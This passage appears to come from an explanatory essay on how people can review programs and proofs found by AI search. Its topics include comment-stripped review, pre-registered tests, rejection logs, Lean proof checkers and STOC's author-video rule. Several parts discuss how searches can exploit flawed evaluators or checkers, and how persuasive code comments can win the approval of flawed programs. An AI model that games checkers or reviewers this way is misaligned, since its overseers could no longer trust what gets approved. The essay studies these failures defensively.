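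A reviewer can also read the stripped version first, write down a verdict, and then read the comments as claims to test. For example, the reviewer can test the comment "No job waits forever" with an endless supply of better jobs, and this rule fails that test. If comments can lower a verdict but never raise it, they can expose errors without getting a bad program approved. But a program would then do best with no comments, so repeated selection would favour programs without explanations.

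### Explanations from someone else

A person, or a model that didn't propose the program, can write an explanation from the stripped code. This keeps the proposer's wording away from the reviewer, as long as the explainer hasn't read the original comments.

The reviewer depends on the explainer's wording instead. Gemini's summary of Bérczi's work on Latin squares was confidently worded and partly wrong, even though nobody had selected it for persuading readers. A team would create a new selection pressure to persuade reviewers if it kept whichever explainer got the most programs approved.

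One way to check an explanation is to have someone else rebuild the program from it and compare the two versions. For the job rule, the test could be whether both versions put the same jobs first in 1,000 random queues. An explanation that left out the one-hour cap would fail if some jobs in those queues had waited longer than an hour. This takes more time than reading a summary, and an explanation that correctly describes what the program does could pass and still be wrong about why it works.

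### Judging the mathematical object

People who only want what a program produces don't need an explanation of the program. Bäuerle and colleagues recommend that interfaces display constructions and pictures prominently. While the user sets up an experiment in AlphaEvolve's interface, an assistant writes the code that draws the pictures, before the proposer has written anything.

*AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes a case where a computer could completely check the object found by the search. The researchers used AlphaEvolve on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Earlier work had proved that getting within a factor of 0.9883 of the best division is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm for it. Such proofs use a small network called a gadget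 to translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one. Putting a better gadget into the same proof gives a stronger theorem.

AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 nodes that lowered the factor to 0.987. Some of the gadget's links have up to 1,429 times the weight of others. The same team used AlphaEvolve to find special networks, called Ramanujan graphs, that show how hard a related problem is on random networks. Earlier computer searches had found suitable graphs with up to 10 nodes, and AlphaEvolve found them with as many as 163.

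To trust the MAX-4-CUT theorem, a mathematician has to trust the general proof and check one gadget, but doesn't have to read the program that found the gadget. Checking is slow because there are 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) ways to assign the gadget's 19 nodes to four groups, so AlphaEvolve also evolved a checker that was 10,000 times faster. The search wouldn't have been practical without it.

An evolved checker could have a flaw, and a search that used it might find a gadget that exploited the flaw. Nagda and colleagues therefore rechecked the final gadgets with the original brute-force algorithm, so they did not have to judge whether the evolved checker looked right.

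This approach doesn't work for something like the job rule, where the program itself is what goes into use.

### Tests and predictions before the verdict

For a program that will be deployed, a team can write extra tests and set the pass mark before anyone reads the code. The search can't fit tests it never uses. Setting both in advance also stops a reviewer who likes the code's comments from choosing easy tests or lowering the pass mark. Sim and colleagues showed how much a team can learn from extra tests when they ran FunSearch's bin packing rules on other datasets.

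A held-out test loses value each time a team uses it. If the team keeps debugging against it, it becomes like the past papers in Kumar and Garrabrant's exam comparison. Suppose a team tries k programs on n random test cases and measures a loss between 0 and 1. With 95% probability, no program's average loss on the test is lower than its expected loss on new cases by more than

√(ln(20k) / 2n).

With 1,000 cases, this limit is 0.039 for one program, 0.055 for 20 and 0.070 for 1,000. It grows slowly with the number of programs, but the formula applies only if the team wrote them all before using the test. If people study the failures and use them to revise the programs, the team needs new cases. Someone also has to think of the right test, because a held-out set of more fixed batches would miss the flaw in the job rule, just as the evaluator did.

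Reviewers can also predict what a program will do before they see its score, so a record score can't influence how they read the code. For the job rule, a reviewer could get ten pairs of jobs and say which job in each pair runs first. Someone guessing would get nine or more right about 1% of the time.

The pairs should include extreme cases. One pair could match the job worth 1, after it has waited five hours, with a newly arrived job worth 4. A reviewer who believed the fairness comment would probably choose the wrong one. This tests what the reviewer understands, so comments can help only if they are accurate enough to improve the predictions.

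Such a test takes time, and useful programs fail it if nobody can predict their behavior, as with the bin packing rule c14. None of the reviewer experiments described earlier used predictions this way, so the test's effect on how many flaws reviewers miss is unknown.

### Keeping a record of rejections

Knowing how often reviewers have already rejected a program can change how an approval should be interpreted. In the earlier calculation, which allowed up to five independent reviews, about 7% of accepted programs were flawed, but the share depended heavily on which review a program passed.

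| Accepted at | Sound programs | Flawed programs | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Second review | 81 | 16 | 16% |
| Third review | 8 | 13 | 61% |
| Fourth review | 1 | 10 | 93% |
| Fifth review | 0 | 8 | 99% |

Most sound programs pass their first review, so by the third review most of the programs still waiting are flawed. A team that allowed only two reviews would accept 891 of the 900 sound programs and 36 flawed ones, which lowers the flawed share of accepted programs to 3.9%. Real reviews aren't fully independent and teams repair some flaws, so the true figures would be less extreme. But a reader who sees only the final approval can't correct for the number of reviews.

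Keeping the record takes almost no effort, because software can log every program that a person opens, rejects or accepts. It is harder to recognise an old program when its text has changed. Comparing programs with comments and names stripped out would catch those where only the comments and names are new. Comparing outputs, as Weindel and Heckel did in their search, would also catch rewritten code.

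### Keeping verdicts out of training

The same log could become training data. To prevent this, a team can store its verdicts where no training process collects them and keep them out of prompts. These steps block the most direct ways that reviewers' approval could influence the proposer. They don't undo earlier training on people's ratings or stop developers from training later models on programs that people chose to publish.

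The drawback is that the proposer doesn't learn from its reviewers' useful corrections. A team can recover much of this benefit by passing on the flaw instead of the verdict. If a reviewer notices that some jobs could wait forever, the team can add a test with a continuous stream of jobs to the evaluator and penalise the longest wait. Later programs then have to satisfy the new test, but the proposer gets almost no information about which code comments the reviewer found convincing.

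The success of ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover is evidence that a search can work without human verdicts in training. But their tasks had strong evaluators, and a team needs human verdicts most when its evaluator is weak.

### When a proof checker decides

If a computer can check a complete proof, acceptance doesn't depend on a reader. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. Comments in the proof, however convincing, don't affect whether the kernel accepts it.

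On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

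Dozens of people had compiled the code by then and obtained the same proof file. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so hidden code in the original couldn't interfere with them.

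Repeating the checks takes a large computer but no knowledge of number theory. Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists one checker that took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another that took just over three minutes on 64. He ran his checks with Claude Code, an assistant that uses the same family of models that found the proof. The assistant ran programs that anyone can run again, and other people got the same answer, so he didn't have to rely on its opinion.

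A proof checker is a kind of evaluator, so it can have gaps too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, including in Lean's kernel and other checkers. He hadn't seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to, but he built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", so users should check them as if they might be deliberately misleading.

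The same method could establish some properties of discovered programs. For example, someone could state formally that every job eventually runs. That statement is false for the rule above, so no valid proof of it would exist. Writing proofs is also getting easier. After OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, another AI model took 17 hours to put the result into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. But a proof covers only the properties someone has stated, and nobody can state everything a company wants from the rule that runs its data centres.

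### Is it the right statement?

People still have to judge whether the formal statement has the intended meaning. For the Riemann hypothesis this was fairly easy. The statement is that if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. This takes two lines of Lean, although they depend on the definition of the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. It worked like a test that a team writes before reading the code.

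A short statement can still be wrong. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) includes a two-line statement named `FermatsLastTheorem`. Fermat's last theorem is about positive whole numbers, but this version also allows zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any attempted proof. The name is unscored text, like `fairness_guarantee` in the job rule.

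A statement that is true but weaker than people think is more dangerous than a false one, because its proof will pass the checker. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main result is a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader could easily assume it did.

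Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated definitions. Persuasive names and comments could matter again, because people have to read thousands of lines of AI-written definitions to decide whether they have the right meaning.

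### Does it matter, and does anyone understand it?

A proof checker also can't decide how important a result is. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the critic Peter Woit objects that OpenAI presented a Lean proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, as part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. He points out that the official problem description excludes this type of existence proof unless it comes with further results. His complaint is about the press release, so it would stand even if the proof were flawless. The Navier–Stokes proof led to a similar argument, because it seems to qualify for its prize only through a controversial loophole, as Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*

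Mathematicians can also believe a proof is correct without understanding it. They believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper but had learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The same was true of the Riemann proof at first. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who wrote that he was publishing the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

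To test whether authors understand their work, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video with every 2027 submission in which an author explains it. The organisers write in STOC 2027's *Explaining the New Policies* that they added this requirement because AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Reviewers still mainly evaluate the paper.

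According to STOC 2027's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the key ideas, the main difficulties and how the authors overcame them. A human author has to be visible and give the talk, although AI may help with the slides. The video can't add claims or proofs that are missing from the paper, so a good talk can't make up for an incomplete argument.

The rule also creates some pressure to persuade. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Production quality doesn't count, but a nervous speaker with a sound result could still lose to a fluent one. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions or more, so watching every video once would take roughly 400 to 800 hours. An author could also rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote.

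Live questions would be harder to prepare for. An engineer who wants to deploy the job rule could explain it to a colleague, who might ask what happens to a job that has waited all day. An engineer who had only read the comments would probably get this wrong. STOC's organisers call their policies experiments and will announce their decisions on February 1, 2027, so it is too early to know whether reviewers can tell from a recording if the speaker understands the work or has only rehearsed the explanation.
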